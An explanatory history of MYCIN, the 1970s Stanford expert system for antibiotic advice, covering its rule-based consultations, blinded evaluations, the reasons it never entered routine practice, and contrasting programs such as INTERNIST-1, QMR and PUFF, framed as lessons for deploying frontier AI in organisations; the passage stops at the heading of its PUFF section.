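# Why MYCIN never entered routine medical practice, and what that implies for deploying frontier AI models in organisations

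## What MYCIN was, how a consultation worked and how good its advice was

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection. Researchers at Stanford University built it between 1972 and 1978, first for bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) and later for infectious meningitis (infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord). It is one of the best-known expert systems, programs that reason from rules written with specialists. In a blinded test, outside specialists approved of its prescriptions slightly more often than those of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. Doctors never used it routinely to treat patients.

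MYCIN is usually said to have stayed out of routine practice because it lacked integration. A doctor had to go to a terminal and type in facts that other computers already held. If good advice failed to reach patients in 1978 because nobody had connected the program to anything, missing connections may also limit what hospitals, companies and public bodies can safely do now with frontier models and agents. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and agents are AI models that carry out a task in many steps by using software tools. Whether the comparison between MYCIN and current AI holds depends first on how good MYCIN's advice was and what a doctor had to do to get it.

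### The problem and the people

A doctor who suspects a severe infection usually has to choose a drug before the laboratory has finished its work. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, breaks the choice into four decisions. The doctor must decide whether the patient has an infection that needs treatment, which organism is causing it, which drugs might work against that organism, and which of those drugs suits this patient, given allergies, age, kidney function and the site of the infection. Growing and identifying an organism generally takes 24 to 48 hours or more, and a very ill patient cannot wait that long, so the doctor has to work from the patient's history and early hints such as the organism's shape under the microscope.

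Many doctors prescribed antibiotics badly. The chapter cites a 1972 study in which Roberts and Visconti followed 1,035 consecutive admissions to a community hospital. A panel of physicians and pharmacists reviewed the treatment of the 340 patients who received antibiotics or similar drugs, and judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. In 112 of the irrational cases the patient did need such a drug, but 62.5% of these patients had received the wrong one for their condition. Specialists in infectious disease could have helped but were not always available, so MYCIN's designers wanted a program that could stand in for them.

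Shortliffe was then a medical student with an interest in computing. Buchanan was a computer scientist who had worked on DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds. Stanley Cohen, the medical school's chief of clinical pharmacology, and Stanton Axline, an infectious-disease physician, supplied the medical knowledge. The book's *Preface* dates the first discussions to the spring of 1972, and Shortliffe's doctoral dissertation described a working version in 1974. Axline suggested the name, which is the ending shared by the names of many antibiotics.

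The group first planned to build a monitor that would check antibiotic prescriptions and flag the inappropriate ones, similar to Cohen's existing project, which warned doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. The monitor would have needed data from three Stanford computers, one each for the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. The team soon saw that it would also need a specialist's knowledge of antibiotics, and that a program with such knowledge could just as well give consultations if a doctor typed in the facts. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* notes that typing was also a short-term way to avoid linking the three machines.

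The team never replaced this stopgap. MYCIN remained a stand-alone system that neither received data from the hospital's other computers nor acted on them. It ran on SUMEX-AIM, a time-shared computer at Stanford that served medical AI researchers around the United States. Because many people used the machine at once, each waited longer when it was busy.

MYCIN's developers added medical knowledge piece by piece. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that asking specialists to state everything they knew was useless, because they were not used to dissecting their own reasoning. Discussing difficult patients with them worked much better, and each inference from these discussions could become one rule. The program had 200 rules in 1975. The mature version had 450 rules plus about 1,000 facts stored in tables, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984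 book. MYCIN listed 120 organisms as possible causes of infection, but its rules tied evidence directly to only 25 of them.

### From a goal to a question

Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces a typical rule, RULE036, in full. The rule concerns an organism that the laboratory has grown but not yet identified. If the organism is gram-negative (does not hold a standard purple stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic (grows without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

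A program can run such rules in two ways. In forward chaining, the user enters everything already known about the patient and the program applies every rule whose conditions hold. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, in which the program starts from a goal, looks up the rules that could settle it, and treats each unknown condition in those rules as a new goal. When no rule can settle a condition, the program prompts the doctor for the answer.

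Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, traces the opening of a consultation in this way:

1. The top goal sits in RULE092. If some organism requires therapy, and the program has also considered organisms that no culture has revealed, then it should list the drugs that may work and choose the best. At the start, the program has no value for the first condition.
2. Two rules can establish that an organism requires therapy. One of them, RULE090, covers any organism that is causing significant disease. But there are no organisms on record yet, so the program asks the doctor whether there are any.
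3. Suppose there is one. RULE090 needs to know whether this organism is significant, because samples often pick up harmless bacteria or contaminants. Five rules bear on that. According to RULE038, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant.
4. No rule infers where a sample came from. So the program asks.
5. The doctor types BLOOD. Blood is normally sterile, so the condition in RULE038 holds, and its conclusion becomes evidence for RULE090, which in turn feeds RULE092.

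Because medical evidence is rarely conclusive, MYCIN also tries the other rules about significance, any of which might strengthen or weaken the conclusion. It skips a rule as soon as one of its conditions turns out to be false, which saves some questions.

The program next has to identify the organism. It asks the doctor for laboratory findings before trying to infer them, since the doctor can read them off a report. It therefore starts by asking for the organism's identity. Early in an illness the answer is usually UNKNOWN. The program then retrieves every rule that draws a conclusion about identity, including RULE036, which requires values for the organism's stain, shape and oxygen requirement. Any missing value becomes a subgoal too. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug worked, the program tries its rules first and asks the doctor only if they fail.

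Every fact and rule has a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose the doctor is sure of the stain but gives the rod shape a certainty of 0.8 and the anaerobic growth 0.6. The program gives the three conditions together the lowest of these values, 0.6, and multiplies it by the strength of RULE036, also 0.6, to get 0.36 in favour of *Bacteroides*. If another rule contributes 0.5 to the same conclusion, the program combines the two values, X and Y, as X + Y(1 − X), which gives 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.68. Under this formula, more supporting evidence can raise the total, but never above 1.

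These numbers are not probabilities. The developers later conceded that their attempt to ground them in probability theory was flawed, and that the numbers mixed the strength of the evidence with the danger of leaving an organism untreated. These flaws seem to have mattered little in practice. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that William Clancey and Gregory Cooper, two members of the group, varied the precision of the numbers over a wide range and found that MYCIN's decisions on a set of meningitis cases barely changed.

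MYCIN ran its rules backwards partly because backward chaining focuses the questions, but *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* attributes the choice in large part to the wish to avoid processing ordinary language. If the doctor had opened the consultation by describing the patient, the program would have had to understand the description, which was a separate research problem in the 1970s. By controlling the dialogue, the program could ask for one specific item at a time and accept an answer of one or two words.

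The drawback was that doctors could not volunteer information, so a doctor who knew the crucial fact about a patient had to wait until the program asked about it. In the mid-1970s Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher, worked on a subsystem that would accept a description at the start, but it never worked well enough to include. Doctors also complained that the order of the questions, which followed the order of the rules, could seem random. In response, the team had the program ask certain standard questions as soon as a culture or an organism came up, although a particular case might not need all of them.

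*Major Lessons from This Work* reports that MYCIN usually asked 50 or 60 questions per case, and that the number rose as the rule base grew. A new rule could add new conditions, and the doctor had to type in any information that MYCIN could not get from the record of the consultation or from another rule. Adding knowledge to MYCIN therefore tended to make it slower to use.

### A consultation from 1978

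The 1984 book prints a full session from June 1978 as *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*. The patient was real, a 34-year-old man whom Stanford had treated for suspected meningitis in January 1977, but MYCIN had no part in the treatment. The laboratory had taken cerebrospinal fluid (CSF, the fluid around the brain and spinal cord) and had seen no organism in it under the microscope. The culture was still growing. A few of the entries give an idea of the work involved:

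| Question number | Fact requested | What the user typed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sex | MAEL (the program corrected this to MALE) |
| 6 | Site, number and date of a pending culture, and whether the laboratory had examined a smear | CSF 1234 30-Jan-77 YES |
| 15 | Recent neurological signs, such as a stiff neck, coma or seizures | YES |
| 23 | Number of days with abnormal neurological signs | 7.2 HOURS |
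| 27 | Four values from the CSF and one from the blood | 100 99 280 5 UNKNOWN |
| 43 | Weight in kilograms | 70 |

The session had 43 numbered questions, but several of them, like 6 and 27, required a whole row of values. The team had arranged these as tables because the items appeared together in the hospital record from which the user was copying.

At question 35, on whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the user typed WHY instead of an answer. The program displayed RULE545, the rule it was working on. Five of the rule's six conditions already held: the infection was meningitis, it was bacterial, the smear showed no organisms, the patient had not had neurosurgery, and the patient was more than ten days old. If the sixth also held, there would be evidence for *E. coli* (0.75) and three other organisms. The user next typed HOW to see how the program had concluded that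 the infection was bacterial, and received a list of seven rules with their certainties. The user then answered the original question by typing Y. The developers put a great deal of work into these explanations because they expected doctors to reject advice they could not inspect.

MYCIN concluded that treatment should cover four organisms, all inferred from clinical evidence alone. It recommended ampicillin with gentamicin, calculated the doses from the patient's weight and warned against mixing the two drugs in one bottle. When the user ruled out ampicillin, it offered penicillin with gentamicin and compared the two plans organism by organism.

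### Three evaluations

The session looks competent, but a reader without training in infectious disease can't tell whether it is, and one good session proves little. The developers knew this and set out to test the program formally, though it took them three attempts to find a fair way to do it.

Shortliffe ran the first evaluation for his 1974 dissertation. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, some on the faculty and some still in advanced training, reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 cases of bacteraemia. Each ran one case on the program and read printouts of the other 14. They approved of just under 75% of the advice. They also complained that a list of typed answers did not give them an adequate feel for the patient, and wondered how the program could manage with only that.

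In the mid-1970s the team repeated the exercise with 15 bacteraemia cases, an improved rule base and ten judges, five of them from outside Stanford. This time the judges received copies of the patients' charts and a small fee, but some still took more than a year to return the forms. Approval was again about 75%.

The developers found this discouraging, as they had wanted approval from a majority of experts in at least 90% of cases before using MYCIN with patients. But the 75% figure was hard to interpret. The judges in both studies knew they were assessing a computer, and some of their comments were about whether a computer should give such advice at all. Nor did anyone know how a human specialist would have scored with the same judges. If specialists often disagree with each other, 75% might be close to the highest achievable score.

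*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a study that dealt with both problems, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The selection had to include bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. For each case, the researchers wrote a detailed summary of everything known before treatment began. They gave it to MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, an infectious-disease research fellow, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

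Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, then rated the prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a uniform format, and had not been told that one of the prescribers was a program. They marked each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable, and the first two counted as approval. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

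| Prescriber | Ratings "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases with approval from most judges (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable pathogen (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
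| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, at 65% against a mean of 55.5% for the five faculty members. This does not show that the program was better than the specialists. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good (p < 0.01), but the scores went as low as the student's 30%, and MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. *Major Lessons from This Work* states more carefully that outside experts disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with Stanford's experts.

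The last column matters more to a patient. MYCIN's drugs covered the true cause in all ten cases. The drugs chosen by three faculty members and the treatment actually given also did, but the hospital's doctors had achieved this by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN achieved the same coverage more selectively. Its selectivity also explains why it failed to win a majority in three cases, since in each it chose penicillin alone when at least half of the judges wanted two drugs.

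Reed Letsinger, then a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the ratings in 1979. Two judges chosen at random disagreed about 4 times in 10 on whether a given prescription was acceptable, which largely explains why nobody scored much above 60%. Letsinger also scored the judges against one another, as if they had been prescribers. Their mean was about 70%, and half of them scored higher than all ten original prescribers, including MYCIN. This comparison is rough, since some of the judges' own choices matched no prescription in the study, but it suggests that MYCIN was about as good as good specialists at one university hospital and probably somewhat worse than the best in the country.

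That is a strong result for a program of 450 rules. Yu and colleagues credited it partly to the program's thoroughness, since it never left out a rare disease once someone had entered it, and partly to its rules being up to date. In one case, the rules already included the right treatment when it had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals.

The study had clear limits, most of which the researchers acknowledged. It used only ten cases, all deliberately hard and from one area of medicine. Yu, the lead author, had also written meningitis rules for the program, although the blinding and the independent choice of cases leave little room for this to have biased the results. The researchers reported that several hundred further cases had confirmed the program's competence, but those tests were not blinded comparisons with doctors.

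A more serious gap, for explaining why MYCIN went unused, is that the input came from prepared summaries. Somebody had already examined the patient, collected the laboratory results, decided what was relevant and written it down. In a real consultation this job falls to a busy doctor at a keyboard, who may mistype, misjudge or leave things out. MYCIN had only limited protection against such errors. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, once mischievously entered amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a baby in the womb, as the source of a male patient's culture, and the program accepted it.

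No one measured what happened to patients, either. The developers reasonably argued for using expert opinion instead, because some patients die despite the best treatment and others recover despite the wrong one, so outcomes in a small study are weak evidence of the quality of a prescription. But expert opinion couldn't show whether MYCIN would have changed what doctors prescribed, or whether patients would have done better as a result. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine steps from the first design of an expert system to its general release. The fourth is testing the quality of its decisions, and the fifth is testing whether the intended users will accept it. MYCIN never reached the fifth step, mainly because its developers expected doctors to reject it as too much trouble to use.

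### Three kinds of integration

"Integration" can mean several different things here, and MYCIN lacked all of them.

Data integration means the program reads what the organisation has already recorded, so nobody has to retype it. MYCIN's users had to type in laboratory results that they knew were stored on other computers in the same building. In a hospital today, the obvious source would be the electronic health record, the computer system where a hospital or clinic keeps patients' data and staff enter orders.

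Even a program that has all the data it needs can be a nuisance if using it is an extra task. Workflow integration means building the program into a step that people already carry out. To use MYCIN, a doctor considering an antibiotic would have had to stop what they were doing, find a free terminal, log on to SUMEX and start a consultation. With the monitor that Cohen's group first had in mind, doctors would have written their prescriptions as usual and received a warning only when something looked wrong.

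Institutional integration means that someone in the organisation pays for the program, maintains it, checks it and answers for its errors. No hospital department ever took on this role for MYCIN. The researchers kept its rules current as part of their research project, and stopped in 1978. Over the next five years, new antibiotics called third-generation cephalosporins changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's rules fell out of date. Connecting MYCIN to the laboratory computers would have given it accurate facts about the patient, but its advice would still have been based on the drugs available in 1978.

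## Why its developers did not put MYCIN on the wards

The Stanford group had planned from the start to test MYCIN on hospital wards. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, they hoped to show that a computer could reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions and the harm these did to patients. They never ran the test, and from late 1978 the program stayed on SUMEX for demonstrations and student projects.

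Popular accounts often present MYCIN's absence from the wards as a rejection. esanum's *A (brief) history and development of AI in medicine* attributes it to legal liability, ethics and the difficulty of fitting such a program into hospital work. Reiter (2024), who remembers the publicity about MYCIN from student days, writes that it never reached clinical use despite beating humans on test cases. From MYCIN and IBM's later Watson products, Reiter concludes that a tool may help doctors in an artificial setting but have little value in a real one.

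MYCIN's developers kept it off the wards because they predicted that doctors would reject it. No hospital had turned it down, and no doctor had tried it on a ward and given up. The developers knew the program and the hospital well, so their prediction deserves some weight. But it was still a forecast, and they published their reasons for it in 1984, when they were already promoting ONCOCIN, a successor designed to avoid MYCIN's faults.

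### The reasons they gave

In their 1984 book, Buchanan and Shortliffe explain the decision in two chapters, *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* and *Major Lessons from This Work*. They give several kinds of reasons, and connecting MYCIN to the laboratory's computers would have addressed only a few of them.

| Kind | Reason | Would a link to the laboratory computers have solved it? |
|---|---|---|
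| Data | Doctors would have had to type in results that other Stanford computers already held | Yes |
| Workflow | Doctors would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type dozens of answers | Only in part, by removing some of the questions |
| Workflow | When SUMEX was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour | Only in part |
| Institution | A research computer could not give doctors a reliable service | No |
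| Institution | Funding for the medical work had ended, and Axline and Yu were leaving Stanford | No |
| Institution | The researchers wanted to work on new programs | No |
| Demand | Most doctors seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics | No |
| Scope | The program knew too little about infections other than bacteraemia and meningitis | No |
| Equipment | Computers that could run Interlisp, MYCIN's programming language, were too expensive | No |

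The developers considered linking SUMEX to the laboratory machines. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* says they rejected the idea because they lacked the resources and because SUMEX would have been too unreliable for doctors even with the link. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives a slightly different account, in which they were prepared to string cables between the computers but could not justify the effort and expense while MYCIN was only a research program.

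This reasoning is circular. The link was not worth building for a research program, and one reason MYCIN remained a research program was that doctors would not tolerate it without the link. The developers faced the same problem with Interlisp, which ran on computers that hospitals and doctors' offices did not have. Moving MYCIN to a smaller machine would have meant rewriting it in another language. The developers knew how much work that was, because someone who knew the code intimately had just done it for CONGEN, a part of DENDRAL. They felt they could justify the effort only if they were convinced that many people would use the result, and they were not convinced of that for MYCIN.

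Judging by the sample consultation from 1978, a link to the laboratory computers would have saved some of the typing. The computers could have supplied the measurements from the patient's cerebrospinal fluid and blood, and probably the details of the culture. This would have made the session shorter and less irritating, but MYCIN would still have needed the doctor to enter whether the patient had a stiff neck, how many hours the symptoms had lasted and whether the infection began in hospital.

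It also would not have put a terminal next to the doctor, who often had an easier way to get advice. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that doctors would rather phone a specialist and discuss the case. A phone call needs no typing, and the doctor can begin with the most important fact. MYCIN had to compete with that call, at least in hospitals that had a specialist to ring.

### Money, people and the "better mousetrap"

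When the project began, its members believed that if they built a program that performed well on an important problem, the world would adopt it. They later called this the "better mousetrap" theory of technology transfer. By 1979 they had evidence that doctors prescribed antibiotics badly and that MYCIN prescribed well. In retrospect they thought it naive to have expected this evidence to be enough. They had underestimated the difference between a good program and one that users would accept, and they had no practical way to move MYCIN from a computer science laboratory into a hospital.

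They also had trouble paying for the work. Government agencies with a clinical mission wanted finished programs that they could send to hospitals, private practices, military bases or even space installations. Because of the early results on bacteraemia, these agencies thought such a program was nearly ready and needed only rules for the other infections, which they seemed to think someone could copy out of textbooks. Other funders understood that the work still needed research, but the group could not persuade them to support the medicine and the computer science together. After three years of support from the US National Institutes of Health, the only funding was for the computer science, and it came from the National Science Foundation and two defence research agencies.

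MYCIN was too unfinished to use in a hospital, yet *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* reports that the system's size and competence made it harder to get money to add more medical knowledge. Its two main infectious-disease specialists were leaving at about the same time.

The researchers had also found weaknesses in MYCIN's design, and they preferred to tackle these in new programs rather than study how doctors would use the old one. Doctoral research gave them a reason to do so. Six dissertations came out of MYCIN and related programs, and a student could more easily write one about a new method of reasoning than about installing terminals. The group also had no one whose job was to run a service.

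A MYCIN service would have permanently needed somebody to keep it up to date, because MYCIN recommended drugs and knowledge about treatment ages fast. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes a program that Miller helped to build at the University of Pittsburgh, which diagnosed diseases but did not choose treatments. The known signs of a typical disease changed by about 1–3% a year, whereas Miller puts the half-life of knowledge about the best treatments at a few years. Although the Pittsburgh program relied on the slower-changing knowledge, its knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years to build and maintain.

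### Whether doctors wanted help

The developers doubted that many doctors would seek MYCIN's advice even if it were convenient. In their 1984 chapter *Anticipating the Second Decade*, Shortliffe and Clancey distinguish a demonstrated need from a recognised one. Statistics may show that doctors as a group prescribe badly, but an individual doctor has no particular reason to think this applies to them. Most doctors seemed quite satisfied with how they chose antibiotics.

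The group's location made this worse. Doctors at a teaching hospital like Stanford's perhaps needed less help with antibiotics than other doctors did, and they did not want it. The developers eventually realised they were designing the program largely for doctors outside universities, whom they did not meet day to day.

The argument from need has a further gap, which the developers did not discuss. The 1972 survey of prescribing that motivated the project showed that doctors made errors, but not why. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (Wyatt, 1999), a commentary on the MYCIN group's early work, lists several possible causes of poor decisions: lack of knowledge, poor data, slips, lack of motivation, and an organisation that makes the right action difficult. Advice helps mainly with the first of these. Wyatt gives the example of a program that advised an emergency department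 on patients with chest pain. It hardly improved matters, because the delays were mostly due to a shortage of beds on the cardiac unit. Some of the doctors who prescribed the wrong antibiotics in 1972 no doubt lacked knowledge, but nobody had measured how many.

### How far the usual explanation holds

*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* states that the developers held back mainly because they believed doctors would find MYCIN unacceptable "for mundane reasons quite separate from its excellent decision-making performance". They could have ignored the departures, the shortage of money and their own lack of enthusiasm, since MYCIN was working and a clinical test would have taken relatively little extra effort. The paper's account is the strongest evidence that integration, not performance, was the obstacle.

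In its closing pages, *Major Lessons from This Work* explains differently why MYCIN was not in routine use, and does not mention the laboratory link. It says that the computers cost too much and that the program had gaps in its medical knowledge and interface, so it would not be a cost-effective tool for problems as narrow as meningitis and bacteraemia.

The two answers are compatible if one explains why there was no ward trial and the other why there was no routine service. A trial on one or two Stanford wards could have used the existing computer and been limited to the infections MYCIN covered. The main worry there was whether busy doctors would bother to use it. A routine service in many hospitals would have needed affordable machines and a program that could help often enough to be worth having, and neither existed in 1978.

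MYCIN's narrow scope also made the workflow problem worse. A doctor has to remember how to log on and how to phrase answers so that the program understands them, and *Major Lessons from This Work* notes that people who use a system only occasionally have no chance to learn its quirks. Few doctors see meningitis every week. They would also have had to judge, before going to the terminal, whether MYCIN covered the patient's infection. Adding rules for other infections would have made the program useful more often but also lengthened the consultations.

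The common claim that performance did not keep MYCIN off the wards is therefore right about the quality of its advice on the infections it covered, but wrong if "performance" includes how often it could have given a useful answer to a doctor choosing an antibiotic. The missing data link was probably one of the smaller failures of integration. A trial in which an assistant gathered the facts and did the typing could have shown whether the advice was worth having once it was convenient to get. Without such a trial, nobody can know whether MYCIN lacked only convenience.

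### What doctors said they wanted

In 1980 the group surveyed doctors about computer consultants in general, and *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports the results. Stanford was hosting a workshop on AI in medicine that August, and the group added a two-day tutorial for local doctors. About a month beforehand, the group sent a questionnaire to everyone who had registered, and 85 doctors (90%) replied. For comparison, it also wrote to 149 doctors who taught at Stanford or practised nearby, of whom 61 (41%) replied. Of the 146 respondents, 44% were academics, 45% were in private practice and the rest were in training. Nearly half had no experience with computers.

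The doctors rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 to 2. A positive score means they considered the ability important. Another 29 tutorial registrants, who worked in basic medical research or medical computing, also gave their views.

| Rank among doctors | A computer consultant should … | Doctors' mean | Others' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions | 1.42 | 1.78 |
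| 2 | be available at any time and place | 1.14 | 1.52 |
| 3 | show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 | 1.48 |
| 4 | make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 | 1.11 |
| 6 | show common sense | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| 9 | take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 | 1.19 |
| 10 | respond to speech and not require typing | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 13 | never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 | −0.22 |
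| 14 | never make a wrong diagnosis | −0.45 | −0.26 |
| 15 | become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 | 0.00 |

(Teach and Shortliffe's text says that the ability to understand and update its own knowledge came second, but their figures put access there, as do Shortliffe and Clancey.)

These results seem to conflict with the developers' reason for shelving MYCIN, which was that they thought it would be too much trouble to use. The doctors ranked low effort ninth and freedom from typing tenth. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* cites the survey as new evidence that both ease of use and access matter. The survey supports the point about access, but the score for effort is weaker evidence for ease of use than the paper suggests.

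However, the conflict is smaller than it first appears. Doctors most wanted a program to explain its reasoning, which MYCIN could already do, if imperfectly. They ranked access second, and MYCIN clearly fell short there because doctors had to find a terminal and log on. The developers had described typing as a slight annoyance and complained mainly about the length of the whole session. The survey doesn't show whether data integration mattered, because none of its 15 statements was about whether a program should read results that other computers already held.

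The doctors may also have had a faster program than MYCIN in mind. In another part of the questionnaire they rated 17 possible effects of computer consultants, and the one they thought least likely was that doctors would use their time less efficiently. At its slowest, MYCIN would have taken up to an hour of their time. If they assumed a computer would be quick, they had little reason to insist on speed. The non-doctors rated low effort at 1.19, against the doctors' 0.35, which was the widest gap between the two groups on any statement. The survey does not show whether people close to medical computing overestimated how much doctors mind effort or had a better idea of how much effort the programs of the time required.

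In a survey like this, a doctor could rate every ability on the list as important without having to choose between them, and nobody asked how many extra minutes a doctor would accept for a good explanation. The averages also hide disagreement. The standard deviation was 1.20 for low effort and 0.80 for explanations, so the doctors differed considerably more about effort, and some of them must have cared about it a lot. Even a doctor who sincerely puts explanations first may abandon a program at the twentieth question. Stated preferences can show what doctors would object to in principle, such as a program that gives orders without reasons. To find out whether doctors would keep using a program on busy days, someone has to give it to them and let them ignore it. Shortliffe and Clancey include this among the steps for evaluating a consultation program, and remark that developers had tested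 most systems only on the quality of their decisions.

The doctors surveyed were also a sympathetic group. More than half had signed up for a course on the subject, and all had some connection with Stanford or its tutorial. Doctors in private practice, who were closer to MYCIN's intended users, had less favourable expectations than academics (0.22 against 0.55 on the same scale of −2 to 2). Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason why a national survey should give markedly different results, but admitted in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty.

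Their first recommendation to designers was to change doctors' routines as little as possible. Ideally, a program should replace something doctors already do and be available where they normally make decisions. This recommendation fits the group's experience with MYCIN best. It fits the high score for access less well, and it hardly follows from the score for low effort.

### Legal responsibility

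Buchanan and Shortliffe do not list liability among their reasons for shelving the program, though it is prominent in popular accounts like esanum's. They mention it when arguing that a program should explain its advice, because a doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding the alternatives may be legally negligent, whatever a computer recommended. In the survey, doctors on average thought it slightly unlikely that computer consultants would cause serious legal and ethical problems (0.32, where a positive score means unlikely), and slightly likely that patients would blame the program for errors in treatment (−0.23).

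Shortliffe and Clancey name legal liability as a practical barrier for the field, along with the difficulty of connecting programs to patient databases and of training users. Liability might well have stopped MYCIN later, but because the ward trial never took place, nobody at Stanford had to settle who would be responsible for a mistake.

### Would the advice have held up?

Some outsiders thought the trouble lay in the programs themselves, not in terminals or cables. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, an essay for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) asked why so few programs were helping doctors with difficult diagnoses. Schwartz was a physician at Tufts University, and Patil and Szolovits worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

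They argued that programs like MYCIN rest on a mistaken idea of what expertise is. Rules look independent but are not, so whoever writes them must foresee how each rule will behave in combination with all the others. As the field widens, new rules interfere with old ones in ways that are hard to predict and repair. The rules also record what experts do but not why, so the program has nothing to fall back on when a case is unusual. Rule-based programs had succeeded mostly outside medicine, in limited tasks where people could live with an occasional error, such as finding faults in telephone lines or configuring computers. Within medicine, they had found practical use only in a few narrow jobs such as interpreting lung-function tests.

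This is a strong argument about large programs. Wyatt agreed twelve years later that the modularity of rules was a myth and that big rule bases had proved hard to maintain. The argument suggests that a lack of money and the departure of specialists do not fully explain MYCIN's narrow scope. Even with enough money and specialists, extending the program from two kinds of infection to all of them might have damaged what already worked.

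Schwartz and colleagues went further and claimed that even fairly small rule-based programs could not perform reliably enough. The limited evidence on MYCIN points the other way. In the blinded test of 1979, its prescriptions covered the true cause of meningitis in all ten cases. But ten cases are too few to reveal much about rare failures. A program that missed the cause in a quarter of such cases, far more often than a hospital would want, would still cover it in all ten about 6% of the time. Schwartz and his two colleagues had themselves worked on programs that reasoned about the causes of disease, the approach they recommended in place of rules.

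### The Greek Oracle

*The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Miller and Masarie, 1990) argues that doctors had not taken to diagnostic programs partly because the designers of INTERNIST-1 and some other 1970s programs had chosen too ambitious a model of how a computer should help. In the "Greek Oracle" model, the doctor gives the program the facts of the case, waits while it works through them, and receives a verdict. Miller and Masarie were criticising their own work, as Miller had helped to build INTERNIST-1, a Pittsburgh program that diagnosed diseases across internal medicine.

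According to Miller's later history of the project, an INTERNIST-1 case usually took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor had to translate the patient's condition into the program's vocabulary of some 5,000 findings, enter the relevant ones and wait while the program slowly worked towards an answer. Like MYCIN, the program ran on SUMEX, and only people with an account there could use it directly. The team had also noticed that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult. Most needed help with some part of the problem, but the program worked through all of it regardless.

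So in the 1980s Miller and Myers, the physician who had led INTERNIST-1, turned its medical knowledge into a set of tools for personal computers called Quick Medical Reference (QMR). A doctor could look up which findings best confirm a suspected disease, or enter three or four findings and get a ranked list of possible causes within seconds or minutes. A doctor who already had a diagnosis in mind could have QMR criticise it by listing the findings that the diagnosis explained, those that it predicted but the patient lacked, and those that the doctor had not yet checked. QMR still offered full consultations.

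MYCIN fits the Greek Oracle description well because it controlled the whole dialogue. Wyatt says that programs of this type patronised their users. MYCIN's developers had reached a similar view by 1984, when they wrote in *Major Lessons from This Work* that the consultation model put doctors in the undesirable position of asking a machine for help, which was hard to sell in medicine. The prescription monitor they had planned in 1972 would have avoided this by leaving the choice of drug to the doctor. It might also have been easier to build, since Schwartz and colleagues point out that a computer can check a doctor's plan far more easily than it can produce one.

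It is hard to say how much of the doctors' reluctance was due to the oracle role, because INTERNIST-1 was also slow and hard to access. QMR changed the role, the speed and the access all at once, so if doctors liked it better, any of the three could be the reason. QMR was quicker even without data integration. Doctors still entered the findings themselves, but a few were often enough.

Wyatt wanted a program that follows the doctor's lead and takes its facts from the electronic patient record. Connecting a program to the record is not enough, because it can only use information recorded in terms it can process. People first have to agree on a standard vocabulary and get doctors and nurses to write in it. Stanford's laboratory computers already held test results in a fairly standard form, but most of what doctors noticed at the bedside was handwritten.

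## Two programs from the same group that doctors did use

The Stanford group helped build two other medical programs that went into service, PUFF in 1979 and ONCOCIN in 1981. Both reasoned from rules, as MYCIN did, and some of the same people worked on all three. PUFF interpreted lung function tests and took its data from a hospital computer. ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy, and doctors entered the data themselves. ONCOCIN is therefore harder to reconcile with the idea that typing kept MYCIN out of routine use.

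### PUFF: from the instrument to a signed report

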